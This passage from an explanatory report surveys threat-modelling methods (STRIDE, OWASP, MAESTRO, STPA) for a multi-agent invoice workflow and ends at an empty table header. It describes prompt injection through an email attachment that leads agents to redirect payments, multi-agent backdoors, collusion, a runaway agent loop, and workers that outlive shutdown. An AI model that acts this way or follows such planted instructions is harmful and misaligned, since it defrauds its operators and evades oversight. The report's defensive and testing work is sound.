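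The same study sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these classifications, and some calls may have been part of simulations. More importantly for multi-agent systems, Anthropic examined each call separately and could not reconstruct the workflows, so the figures don't measure how autonomous a whole system is or what happens when one agent's output triggers another agent.

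Human reviewers may also provide very little oversight. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless.

In one experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

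People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Putting a person behind the classifier would therefore have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would still have faced all the interruptions.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not hurt their own projects, so a finance officer handling the company's money might be more careful than they were. Anthropic also reports that serious unrequested harm was less common in automated sessions (2.4%) than in manually approved ones (6.3%). But those figures come only from sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The planted-command result is stronger evidence, and its margin is wide enough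 that the study's weaknesses probably don't reverse it for coding. It is much less certain how far the result applies to payments.

IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since rarely overruling it or responding very fast may signal rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. A company can directly measure the share of bad requests a reviewer catches by planting a known number of them, and this works as easily for a reviewer agent as for a person.

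### A $50,000 failure without an attacker

Some failures develop too quickly for any approver to stop. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, deals mainly with attackers but also describes an accident. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent entered a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

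*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case in more detail. A financial services company had given the agent read and write access to its billing databases so it could reconcile ledger anomalies. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping.

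The agent was making more than four calls a second, at roughly $3 each. If someone had taken ten minutes to notice and stop it, it would have made about 2,500 calls and spent over $8,000. Budget alerts would have been slower still. On Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), a call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost reaches the billing data a day later.

The loop required a bad value, a failed tool and an agent free to keep trying, so a component test with valid records and a working formatting tool would not have triggered it. With several agents, a loop can be harder to recognise. The payments agent might return an invoice because the date is malformed, and the intake agent might reread the attachment and send the same date again. Each message looks like an ordinary reply, and the total can grow without either agent exceeding its own limit.

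Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security vendor's count of incidents, includes similar cases. It lists runaway API bills and endless loops under financial harm, but gives the number of such incidents as 10 in one place and 19 in another.

A hard limit on calls works better here than an alert. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which a poisoned source kept suggesting new topics to a research agent. The agent made 500 calls, the demonstration's maximum, when it had no controls, but only one when it had a call budget, a limit on how deeply tasks could create further tasks, and an automatic stop. The same limits would stop an accidental loop, so a test should include both an attack and an accidental loop. It should also include a legitimate task that needs many calls, because a limit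 that halts everything after one call is useless.

### Whether less autonomy is safer

One remedy is to lower the autonomy again and have the finance officer review all 200 payments. The planted-command experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect, if payments resemble coding commands. If the officer catches 17% of bad payments among the first 50 and 5% among the rest, reviewing all 200 in one sitting catches 8% on average. Reviewing only the 20 large payments catches 17% of the bad ones in that group. If fraud is spread evenly over the money, this shorter review prevents 13.6% of the losses, compared with 8% for the full review. If fraud is spread evenly over the payments, it catches only 1.7% of the bad ones. Reviewing fewer payments is therefore better only when the team knows where the risk is, and an impostor who learns the limit will request amounts below it.

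Approval also slows the agent down, which catch rates don't measure. Even an inattentive officer cannot approve four payments a second. A low autonomy setting therefore protects well against a flood of payments, though it may protect poorly against a single bad one. Approval also has to cover the right action. Requiring it before each payment would not have stopped the accounting agent's loop if, as Churchill's account suggests, the agent made the expensive calls while it was still trying to repair a record.

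Tight settings reduce the amount of useful work done, and people avoid them. Anthropic reports that teams using the automated classifier complete about 25% more code changes, although the keenest teams may have adopted it first. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. A threat model that assumes every action needs approval will be wrong about those sessions.

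A compromise is to set autonomy by the type of action. IMDA describes how the automation company Dayos does this for internal IT requests. An agent handles about 60% of them alone, including password resets, and a person audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos sorts requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. These criteria are sensible, but a reversible action can have irreversible effects. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, resetting it again does not undo what the impostor did with the account in the meantime.

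In the invoice workflow, a change of bank details is equivalent to that reset. The officer's time is better spent phoning suppliers before these changes, which are far rarer than payments. The team can test this check by sending a forged request that includes a phone number, because an officer who calls that number will reach the impostor.

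## Expert threat catalogues and the gaps between them

After a team has decided who approves which actions, it still has to list everything else that could go wrong. Few people could do this well from memory, so security specialists publish catalogues of threats. To use one, a team divides its system into parts, marks the boundaries between them, and checks each part and boundary against every entry. It records which threats apply and why it dismissed the others.

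An outside catalogue also makes threat coverage a more reliable measure, because a team can't delete inconvenient entries from a list that someone else maintains. Measured coverage still depends on which threats the specialists thought of and how the team divides its system.

### STRIDE and the invoice workflow

STRIDE is a general checklist that Microsoft developed for ordinary software, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The invoice workflow has nine elements (four agents, four message links and the notes file), so checking each one for all six kinds of threat produces 54 questions. The table gives one finding for each kind.

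| Threat | Meaning | Finding in the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An impostor writes to the mailbox as a known supplier |
| Tampering | Changing data improperly | Any agent can alter or delete another agent's note |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | If notes carry no author's name, nobody can show which agent wrote a false one |
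| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong party | A supplier's account number reaches a stranger by email |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Thousands of fake invoices fill the payment queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | The intake agent gets the records agent to change an account number |

The findings on disclosure and privilege appear only if the analyst follows a request through several agents.

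STRIDE is less helpful when nobody does anything improper. The intake agent might misread a genuine email and write a false note. An analyst could file this under tampering, but the usual remedy of restricting who can write to the file wouldn't help, because the intake agent is supposed to write there. None of the six categories prompts the analyst to ask whether the reviewer agent will check less carefully after weeks of notes marked "already checked", or whether two agents that share a model will misread the same document.

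Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) makes the related criticism that STRIDE does not explicitly consider the effects of several agents interacting. It still recommends STRIDE as a starting point, with additional categories for AI.

### OWASP's list and the layers of MAESTRO

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) takes OWASP's existing list of threats to AI agents and applies it to systems where several agents work together.

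The list had fifteen entries at the time, T1 to T15. Many apply to a single agent, such as memory poisoning (T1), in which an attacker plants false data in an agent's memory, and tool misuse (T2). Others concern groups of agents. Communication poisoning (T12) covers false information in the channels between agents, and rogue agents (T13) covers malicious or compromised members of a group. In human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), a person exploits the trust and delegation between agents.

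These entries overlap. The false note in the invoice workflow fits T1, T12 and T14, so a team could count one test towards three threats. Teams also need to check the suggested defences against their actual system. For communication poisoning, OWASP recommends requiring several agents to agree before a critical decision, but this adds little protection if they all run on the same model.

The guide uses this list together with MAESTRO, a framework that Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, two months earlier. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers:

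1. foundation models, the language models on which the agents run
2. data operations, including databases and stored documents
3. agent frameworks, the software used to build agents
4. deployment and infrastructure, such as cloud servers
5. evaluation and observability, meaning tests, logs and monitoring
6. security and compliance, including any agents that act as security tools
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and other agents

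A team assigns its components to these layers and checks each layer for the threats specific to it. It then looks for threats that cross layers, rates their likelihood and impact, plans responses and keeps monitoring. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure at layer 4 and uses that access to plant false data at layer 2, which corrupts the next version of the model at layer 1.

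### One fraud, layer by layer

The fraud against the invoice workflow crosses more layers than Huang's example. The table shows one reasonable way to assign its events.

| Event | Layer | Finding from that layer alone |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor emails the intake agent as a supplier | 7 | Outsiders can impersonate suppliers |
| The software passes the attachment to the model without marking it as untrusted | 3 | Input validation is weak |
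| The model obeys an instruction in the attachment | 1 | A crafted document can mislead the model |
| The intake agent writes a false note, and the records agent relies on it to change the account number | 2 | The notes file can contain false data |
| The reviewer agent compares the payment with the altered record | 6 | A checking agent relies on data that others can change |
| The logs show four agents doing permitted work | 5 | Monitoring raises no alarm |

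Layer 4 is not involved. Each of these findings might be rated moderate on its own, but together they let a stranger redirect the company's money. Considering them together also helps the team decide where to intervene. For example, accepting confirmations only from the finance officer's login stops the fraud at layer 2, even though the model at layer 1 is still easy to mislead.

The cross-layer step is the least developed part of MAESTRO. Huang lists 50 threats for individual layers but only five broad kinds of cross-layer threat, such as data leakage and lateral movement (using access to one layer to reach another). Beyond these, Huang only instructs analysts to examine how the layers interact. Seven layers form 21 pairs and 210 ordered routes through three layers, so a team needs some way to choose which to examine.

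One way is to start from a known weakness and trace what feeds into it and what it can affect. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a scanner called TITO that searches a code repository for signs of agents, such as tool registries and memory systems, then assesses each finding in this way. Such a scan could find a route from the mailbox to the notes file, but code alone can't show what the agents will write there.

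A bigger problem for multi-agent systems is that MAESTRO's layers separate kinds of technology, while each agent spans several layers. A team could examine every pair of layers within the intake agent without asking how its notes affect the reviewer agent. A grid with a row for each of the four agents and a column for each of the seven layers would help, if the team also drew the links between rows. The grid would also show whether all four agents use the same model.

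### Revisions and clashing numbers

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), version 1.1 of its main threat list, appeared in December and adds two entries to the original fifteen. T16 covers abuse of the protocols between agents, such as MCP and A2A, and T17 covers compromised models, tools and other supplied components. The entry on rogue agents includes "infectious backdoors", through which one compromised agent spreads malicious logic to others. OWASP's page for the multi-agent guide still lists version 1.0, so a team that follows only the guide will work from the older list.

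The catalogues' numbering has also diverged. *Threat Taxonomy*, a page from a separate playbook based on the OWASP guide, adds entries numbered up to T47 and twelve "blindspot" threats. T17 means semantic drift in the playbook but supply chain compromise in OWASP's current list. The playbook warns that its extra numbers apply only within it, but a report that says "T17 passed" could still mislead a reader. Test reports should give the threat's name and the list's version.

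Some of the playbook's additions are useful for groups of agents, such as the one on permissions or data that change between a check and the action it authorises. In the invoice workflow, the reviewer agent might approve a payment just before the records agent changes the supplier's account number. If the payments agent looks up the number again before sending the money, it will pay an account the reviewer did not approve.

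According to the playbook's *Case Studies*, a team using only the original fifteen entries would have missed important findings, including a runaway agent. The compilers of the longer list probably drew their additions from the same cases, and if so, this is weak evidence for the longer list.

MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is instead a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, with real cases and defences. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the Spring 2025 release, which had 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to final impact, and added 19 techniques, including impersonation and the poisoning of documents that a model retrieves. The real cases are an advantage over lists of merely conceivable attacks, but a catalogue of attackers' techniques is little help in identifying accidents.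 MITRE keeps updating ATLAS, so a team should check the current release before relying on this description.

### What the extension paper adds

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (August 2025), Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compare the guide with research on multi-agent security. They propose 17 more classes of threat, and judge that the guide omits ten of them and partly covers the other seven.

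The catalogues only partly cover benign goal drift, in which a task changes unintentionally as agents pass it on. For example, the finance officer might ask for all overdue invoices with complete paperwork to be paid, but the intake agent might tell the payments agent to pay all overdue invoices, leaving out the paperwork condition. OWASP's nearest entry describes an attacker manipulating an agent's goals, so a tester who follows it might plant a malicious instruction and never check whether agents pass on an honest one accurately.

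Another class covers errors that spread between agents. In the paper's example, an agent invents a software function and a verifier accepts it because the agent has been reliable before. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt say the guide treats hallucinations as isolated events, which seems unfair because the fifteen original entries included cascading hallucinations. But OWASP defines that entry mainly as an attack, even though in its own example an agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one and misleads the agents after it.

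A multi-agent backdoor is a hidden capability in a model's weights that lets copies of the model coordinate secretly. A component test could easily miss it because there is no second copy to coordinate with. The "infectious backdoors" in OWASP's newer list are somewhat different because they spread from a compromised agent to others, whereas copies of a backdoored model would all have the capability from the start.

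Defences can also cause harm. A filter that cleans or paraphrases messages may remove a detail that the receiving agent needs. In the invoice workflow, a filter for bank account numbers might delete an invoice number with the same format, and the payments agent might then settle the wrong invoice. The team should test the filter with legitimate messages as well as attempted leaks.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt report no experiments of their own. They illustrate each class with a short scenario and collect test methods from other researchers. One method, chaos engineering, is to deliberately delay or corrupt messages and see how the group copes. Another is to plant false information with chosen agents and measure how far it spreads through networks of different shapes. They also suggest letting agents interact for 100 steps and looking for anything odd. The paper is a good source of hypotheses,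 but it doesn't establish how often any of these failures occur.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure the gaps more systematically in a study they prepared as a response to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

They began with an 86-chapter description of how companies build and run agent systems. They prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component, boundary and pattern of operation described, and to explain why each threat differed from those already known for single AI models that keep no memory between requests. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, which led to corrections and deletions. The final list groups related threats into 193 main items in nine categories.

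Nguyen and colleagues then scored 16 frameworks against every item on a three-point scale, with 1 as the lowest mark. They regarded an average of 2 as the minimum to expect. The headline coverage figures appear to be the percentage of the 193 items that scored above 1. For example, the US Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines scored above 1 on 12 items, which matches their reported coverage of 6.2%. The table uses this relationship to convert between counts and percentages for six of the frameworks.

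| Framework | Type of document | Items with some coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Five documents on agent security | 126 (65.3%) |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | General AI security practices from 2023 | 98 (50.8%) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on managing AI risk | 94 (48.7%) |
| US Government Accountability Office | Audit questions for federal agencies from 2021 | 79 (40.9%) |
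| Cisco A2A Scanner | Technical controls for the A2A protocol | 28 (14.5%) |
| US Defense Innovation Unit | Guidelines for responsible AI | 12 (6.2%) |

OWASP had the highest coverage overall and in the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had the highest coverage in the development and operation phases. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

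The least covered category was non-determinism, which concerns systems that can behave differently on repeated runs. Its mean score was 1.231, so at most about 23% of its scores were above the lowest mark. Data leakage was the next least covered, with a mean of 1.340 and at most 34% of scores above the lowest mark.

The study also states that no framework covered more than half of any category. This claim can't use the same measure as the headline figures, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover more than half of at least one category. It could hold under a stricter definition, such as counting only items with the top mark.

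### What the scores measure

The coverage figures favour breadth over detail. ENISA's framework came second, although Nguyen and colleagues themselves say it contains no guidance on prompt injection or the exploitation of trust between agents. The Government Accountability Office's framework at least partly covers 79 items but gives no specific technical controls. The Cisco scanner covers only 28, but it specifies digital signatures, authentication and protection against replayed tasks, so a team securing A2A connections would probably learn more from it. OWASP also had an advantage because it was scored on a suite of five documents.

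Every percentage depends on the AI-generated list, which supplies the denominator. One item on the list contains more than 100 threats and another only three, but each item counts once. If an editor merged 20 items that OWASP doesn't cover into five, OWASP's coverage would rise from 65.3% to 70.8% without any change to its guidance.

The prompt may also have led to repetition. The model had to explain how each threat was specific to multi-agent systems, and its explanation was often that a shared component affects every agent that uses it. It applied this reasoning to message gateways, storage volumes, model repositories and software that recommends settings, among others. These cases may need different fixes, but for a threat model they are largely the same idea. The source description also covered particular products in detail, including an NVIDIA framework, so a general security guide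 could score lower for leaving out problems specific to software that many teams don't use.

A human reviewer can remove implausible entries but will find it much harder to notice threats the AI model left out. The study's single reviewer had about 1,700 candidates to check. If the model and its source material both missed a threat, any framework could omit it without lowering its score.

*ThreatForest* (2026) provides some evidence on the quality of AI-written threat lists. Language models gave 84 threat statements a mean score of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. A single request to the same model scored 0.71, higher than the paper's more elaborate system. The system also scored poorly at matching threats to known attack techniques. Because the raters were language models, these scores don't show how many of the threats were real or how many the system missed. The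 results support using AI to draft a list for people to check, but not treating the draft as complete.

Small differences between frameworks therefore mean little. ENISA leads NIST by only four items, and a slightly different list could reverse their order. OWASP's lead of 28 items over ENISA is more convincing, especially since OWASP wrote its material for agents. The low scores for non-determinism are also plausible, because older security guidance generally assumes that software behaves predictably.

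### From catalogue entry to test

A catalogue gives developers, testers and managers common names for known threats, and it can alert a team to attacks it has never encountered. But it gives little indication of how likely each threat is. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, list an obscure fault in the software that speeds up a model alongside approval fatigue, which almost any company with a human approver could face.

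They planned to classify each threat as already used by attackers, demonstrated by researchers, or only theoretical. A team can add the same classification to its threat model, along with the source of the evidence. The classification doesn't measure likelihood, because a common accident may attract no attackers and little research, and a demonstrated attack may require access that no outsider has.

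No one can prove that a threat catalogue is complete. The lists from OWASP and from Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt both cover multi-agent systems, yet they differ, and where they agree, the reason could be that they draw on the same research and assumptions. A team should therefore also examine the interactions in its own system without a ready-made list, for instance by using hazard analysis with guide words such as "late" or "missing".

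Catalogue entries become useful for red-teaming when the team rewrites them for its own system. "Communication poisoning" is too vague to test. The invoice team could instead write that a false note causes the records agent to replace an account number, and the reviewer agent then approves a payment to the new account. This version specifies which agents to run together, what data to plant and what result to look for in the bank's test environment. In a second version, the intake agent could write the false note after misreading a genuine email, which would test the same route without an attacker.

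## Structured methods for listing emergent behaviours

The invoice team can adapt a catalogue entry to its own workflow only if somebody has already catalogued the threat. To list group behaviours that nobody designed, the team has to examine how its own agents interact. It can start from the commands and information the agents exchange, from known ways that groups of agents fail, or from records of real runs.

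### Starting from interactions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and used in aviation, autonomous vehicles, and other high-risk fields. Many older methods trace an accident back to a part that failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that STPA also covers losses that occur when every component is working properly.

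The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. In the invoice workflow, one loss is paying the wrong party, and one hazard is a payment queued for an account that the supplier doesn't own.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each command, called a control action, and ask when it would be unsafe because it was missing, harmful, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
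4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and write a constraint to prevent it.

The table applies the last two steps to one control action, the finance officer's command to stop the workflow.

| Question | Unsafe control action | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The officer lets the workflow continue while it pays an impostor | The logs show only permitted actions |
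| Harmful | The officer stops it halfway through a batch, and the agents pay some invoices again after the restart | The agents had not yet marked those invoices as paid |
| Mistimed | The officer stops it after the bank has sent the money | The alert waited overnight in a queue |
| Wrong duration | The officer restarts it while a false note is still in the notes file | Nobody is responsible for cleaning the file |

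A team that tests the agents one at a time would probably never think of the premature restart, because it can cause harm even when no agent malfunctions.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a slightly finer checklist, which separates actions in the wrong order from other timing errors, and actions that last too long from those that stop too early. It applies the checklist to how data scientists modify language models that call outside services, and reports that language models were effective at working through the questions systematically.

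*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send email. The paper lists the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and how the agent could damage it. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. With no attacker involved and every tool working as intended, the agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues.

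From this, Doshi and colleagues derived a requirement to keep private information out of notification emails. They turned it into a rule, enforceable by software outside the agent, that no email may contain details its recipient should not see. To check the rule, they built a formal model of the agent and searched it for violations with a program called Alloy. Without the rule, Alloy quickly found leaks in the model. With the rule and related safeguards, it found none in the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result applies to a model rather than a running agent, and it depends on every piece of data carrying the right privacy label. But the same analysis would suit a link between agents, since an agent can call another agent much as it calls a tool.

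Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a system that includes people. They used public documents to reconstruct a generic AI company in which engineers direct a coding agent and a safety team can stop it. They then applied three methods, which produced different findings:

- With STPA, they found that the safety team could stop the agent too late, either because the decision procedure was slow or because the alert was delayed.
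- With Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which looks for gaps in a written description of who controls what, they found a named controller who could expand the agent's deployment but none who could reduce it.
- With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in work combine, they found four ways in which well-designed controls could deteriorate.

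One of the FRAM findings illustrates emergent behaviour. The agent adds code, tests and documentation to the company's codebase. Reviewers later use that codebase to judge what is normal, and the agent reads it before writing more code. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should detect the bias may come to share it without any control failing at a particular moment.

These findings are hypotheses about a generic company rather than observations of a real one. FRAM in particular is meant for studying how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to evade the controls, so attackers need a separate analysis.

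*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The tool also has validators, a voting procedure, a gate that controls what it exports, and an engineer on call. The analysis found hazards such as a report going out by email before anyone had resolved its validation errors, and the model's governing rules changing between runs. A multi-agent workflow could easily have the same problems.

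STPA suits a hierarchy better than a group of equals. The intake agent's notes aren't commands, so an analyst could leave the notes file off the control diagram. It is safer to treat anything that changes another agent's behaviour as a control action, even if it was only meant as a record.

### Starting from known group failures

An analyst who considers one command at a time can still miss failures that involve the whole group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six such failures in systems where one organisation controls all the agents. It was the Gradient Institute's first report on the subject and preceded the study the Australian government published in August 2026.

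Hammond and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of settings in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, including agents that work for competing owners. They distinguish three failure modes according to the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. Conflict is a failure to cooperate when goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that harms other people, for example when pricing agents keep prices high. They also list seven risk factors:

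- information asymmetries, where agents know different things
- network effects, where a small change to an agent or link greatly affects the group
- selection pressures, where training or competition rewards undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, where agents keep adapting to one another and create feedback loops
- commitment and trust problems, where agents cannot make promises that others can rely on
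- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has
- multi-agent security, which covers the new openings that interaction gives to attackers

The table matches the Gradient Institute's six failure modes with their closest counterparts. The matches are approximate.

| Failure mode (2025) | Meaning | Closest in Hammond and colleagues | Treatment in the 2026 report |
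|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents accept one agent's error and build on it | Network effects | Failure mode with the same name |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misunderstand, lose or ignore information | Miscoordination; information asymmetries | Failure mode with the same name |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents with similar models fail on the same input | Network effects | Risk factor for cascades and false consensus |
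| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and strengthen a mistaken majority view | Network effects; destabilising dynamics | Risk factor for false consensus |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent wrongly assumes what others know or will do | Miscoordination | Mechanism behind communication failures |
| Mixed-motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets and produce a bad joint result | Miscoordination, conflict and collusion | Risk factor when organisations share an environment |

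An example from the 2025 report shows how an accurate message can cause harm. An agent managing an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes this to mean that the substation is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout.

Monoculture and conformity can look identical, since both end with agents agreeing on a wrong answer. A tester can tell them apart by having each agent answer without seeing the others' answers. If the agents still make the same mistake, conformity isn't the cause. The two also need different remedies, because hiding the other agents' votes doesn't fix a blind spot that the agents already share.

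None of the six failure modes corresponds directly to selection pressures, commitment problems, emergent agency or multi-agent security, partly because Reid and colleagues (2025) deliberately focused on cooperative agents that fail through unreliability and gave less attention to deception and outside attackers. A team whose agents negotiate with other companies will therefore need the longer list from Hammond and colleagues. Neither list is a set of tests. *New report multi agent risks from advanced AI*, which announced Hammond and colleagues' work, acknowledges that researchers still need new methods to detect how and when these risks arise.

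In the Australian AI Safety Institute's 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish failures from risk factors, which are conditions that make failure more likely, such as agents sharing a model or passing work on in free text. They list ten risk factors for systems controlled by one organisation. This list is more useful to designers than the 2025 one because they can look for the conditions before anything goes wrong, and one condition can lead to several failures.

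The later report adds failures that the six modes cover poorly. In shared-understanding drift, agents gradually change what their terms and files mean, although each reasons sensibly from the information it has. In context leakage, one person's information appears in work for someone else. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in about 40% of tasks that involved summarising multi-party meetings, despite explicit privacy instructions in their prompts. Worker agents may also keep running after someone shuts down the orchestrator that started them.

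Using different models is a common way to reduce shared mistakes, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The group that spent days looking for a contact list that didn't exist also included models from several companies. Different models should catch some errors that identical ones miss, but a team should measure how many rather than assume that the models' errors are independent.

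### Starting from records of real runs

Past failures are another source of behaviours to list. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did. They used grounded theory, which means forming categories from the material while reading it. An early version covered more than 200 tasks in seven software frameworks and involved six expert annotators.

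The version from October 2025 describes a taxonomy based on close analysis of 150 traces and a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from the seven frameworks. Cemri and colleagues also developed a way for a language model to label traces, which makes larger collections practical. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), the taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This high score shows that people applied the categories consistently, but another team might have devised different ones.

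Reid and colleagues report that about a third of the failures in MAST occurred between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories and gives a more detailed breakdown. The most common failures included repeating a completed step (15.7%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%). Agents wrongly approved a bad result in 9.1% of cases and failed to ask for clarification in 6.8%. The paper presents these as rates from its own runs, but its total for failures between agents (32.3%) is so close to Reid and colleagues' figure that it may not be independent evidence.

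Some behaviours don't fit MAST's categories well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three observed failures with MAST, two of which matched its categories. In one, agents who criticised each other's work abandoned a correct minority view. In the other, later agents expressed confidence without checking the earlier evidence. In the third failure, the agents drifted towards a midpoint between their estimates, which no single category describes well.

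Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied group discussions in more detail. They ran groups of agents on 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations and coding. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 of them after more than one round of discussion. Language models summarised the failures and sorted them into a taxonomy, which the researchers partly edited by hand.

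The main problem was that agents failed to recover from mistakes. In 94.9% of the failed runs, they missed or lost a chance to correct an error. Many failures appeared in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. In a sample of 500 successful discussions, 91.2% also contained at least one error. But agents kept a mistaken view of the problem throughout the discussion in 60% of failed runs and only 8% of successful ones. A team that reads only its failed runs would learn little about which mistakes its agents can recover from.

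Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Giving agents access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. The experiments used open-weight models, some of them very small, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current systems. These failures are still worth testing for, especially in workflows where a reviewer agent sees the other agents' conclusions before it forms its own.

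Records also miss some failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite unrelated to the threat modelling framework of the same name, reports that about 75% of failures produced no error message. The agents returned plausible but unusable answers, and somebody had to inspect the output to notice. Language models that judged the same outputs also disagreed about the detailed causes. A company that logs only crashes and rejected actions would miss most failures of this kind.

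### A procedure for the invoice workflow

The approaches complement each other reasonably well. Analysts can use STPA to examine individual links, the lists of group failures to examine all the agents together, and traces to identify failures that have already occurred. FRAM covers how ordinary behaviour accumulates over time, which the others tend to miss.

The team starts by mapping every resource that one agent can affect and another can detect, whatever its official purpose. The obvious ones are the four message links and the notes file. The supplier database is another, because the reviewer agent can see what the records agent writes there. The payment queue carries information in both directions, since the payments agent writes descriptions and learns from rejections. If the agents share a usage quota for their language model, a busy intake agent can slow the reviewer agent without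 sending it anything.

Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed to deal with people may be dealing with agents, and this could apply to the supplier mailbox. If a supplier uses an agent to write its emails, the invoice workflow includes an agent that the company cannot inspect or stop. Counting this link brings the total to nine.

For each link, the team asks the four STPA questions. What happens if the information or command is missing? What if it is present but harmful? What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? What if its effect lasts too long or ends too soon? With nine links, this gives 36 prompts, some of which will have no sensible answer.

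Next, the team considers all four agents together, using the six failure modes and seven risk factors as prompts. It might ask what would happen if every agent made the same mistake, if each assumed another had checked the invoice, or if two agents' targets conflicted. The MAST categories add practical questions, such as whether anyone would notice if two agents kept repeating the same step.

The team then imagines the workflow running for several months. It asks what each run leaves behind, which agents will later treat that material as fact, and which habits would make the work faster. It should also ask what happens when the company changes the language model. Carlucci and colleagues note that a new model can suddenly behave differently while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one.

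Finally, the team records each plausible behaviour with its cause, route, harm and test. The table shows ten results.

| Source of question | Behaviour and cause | Route | Harm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
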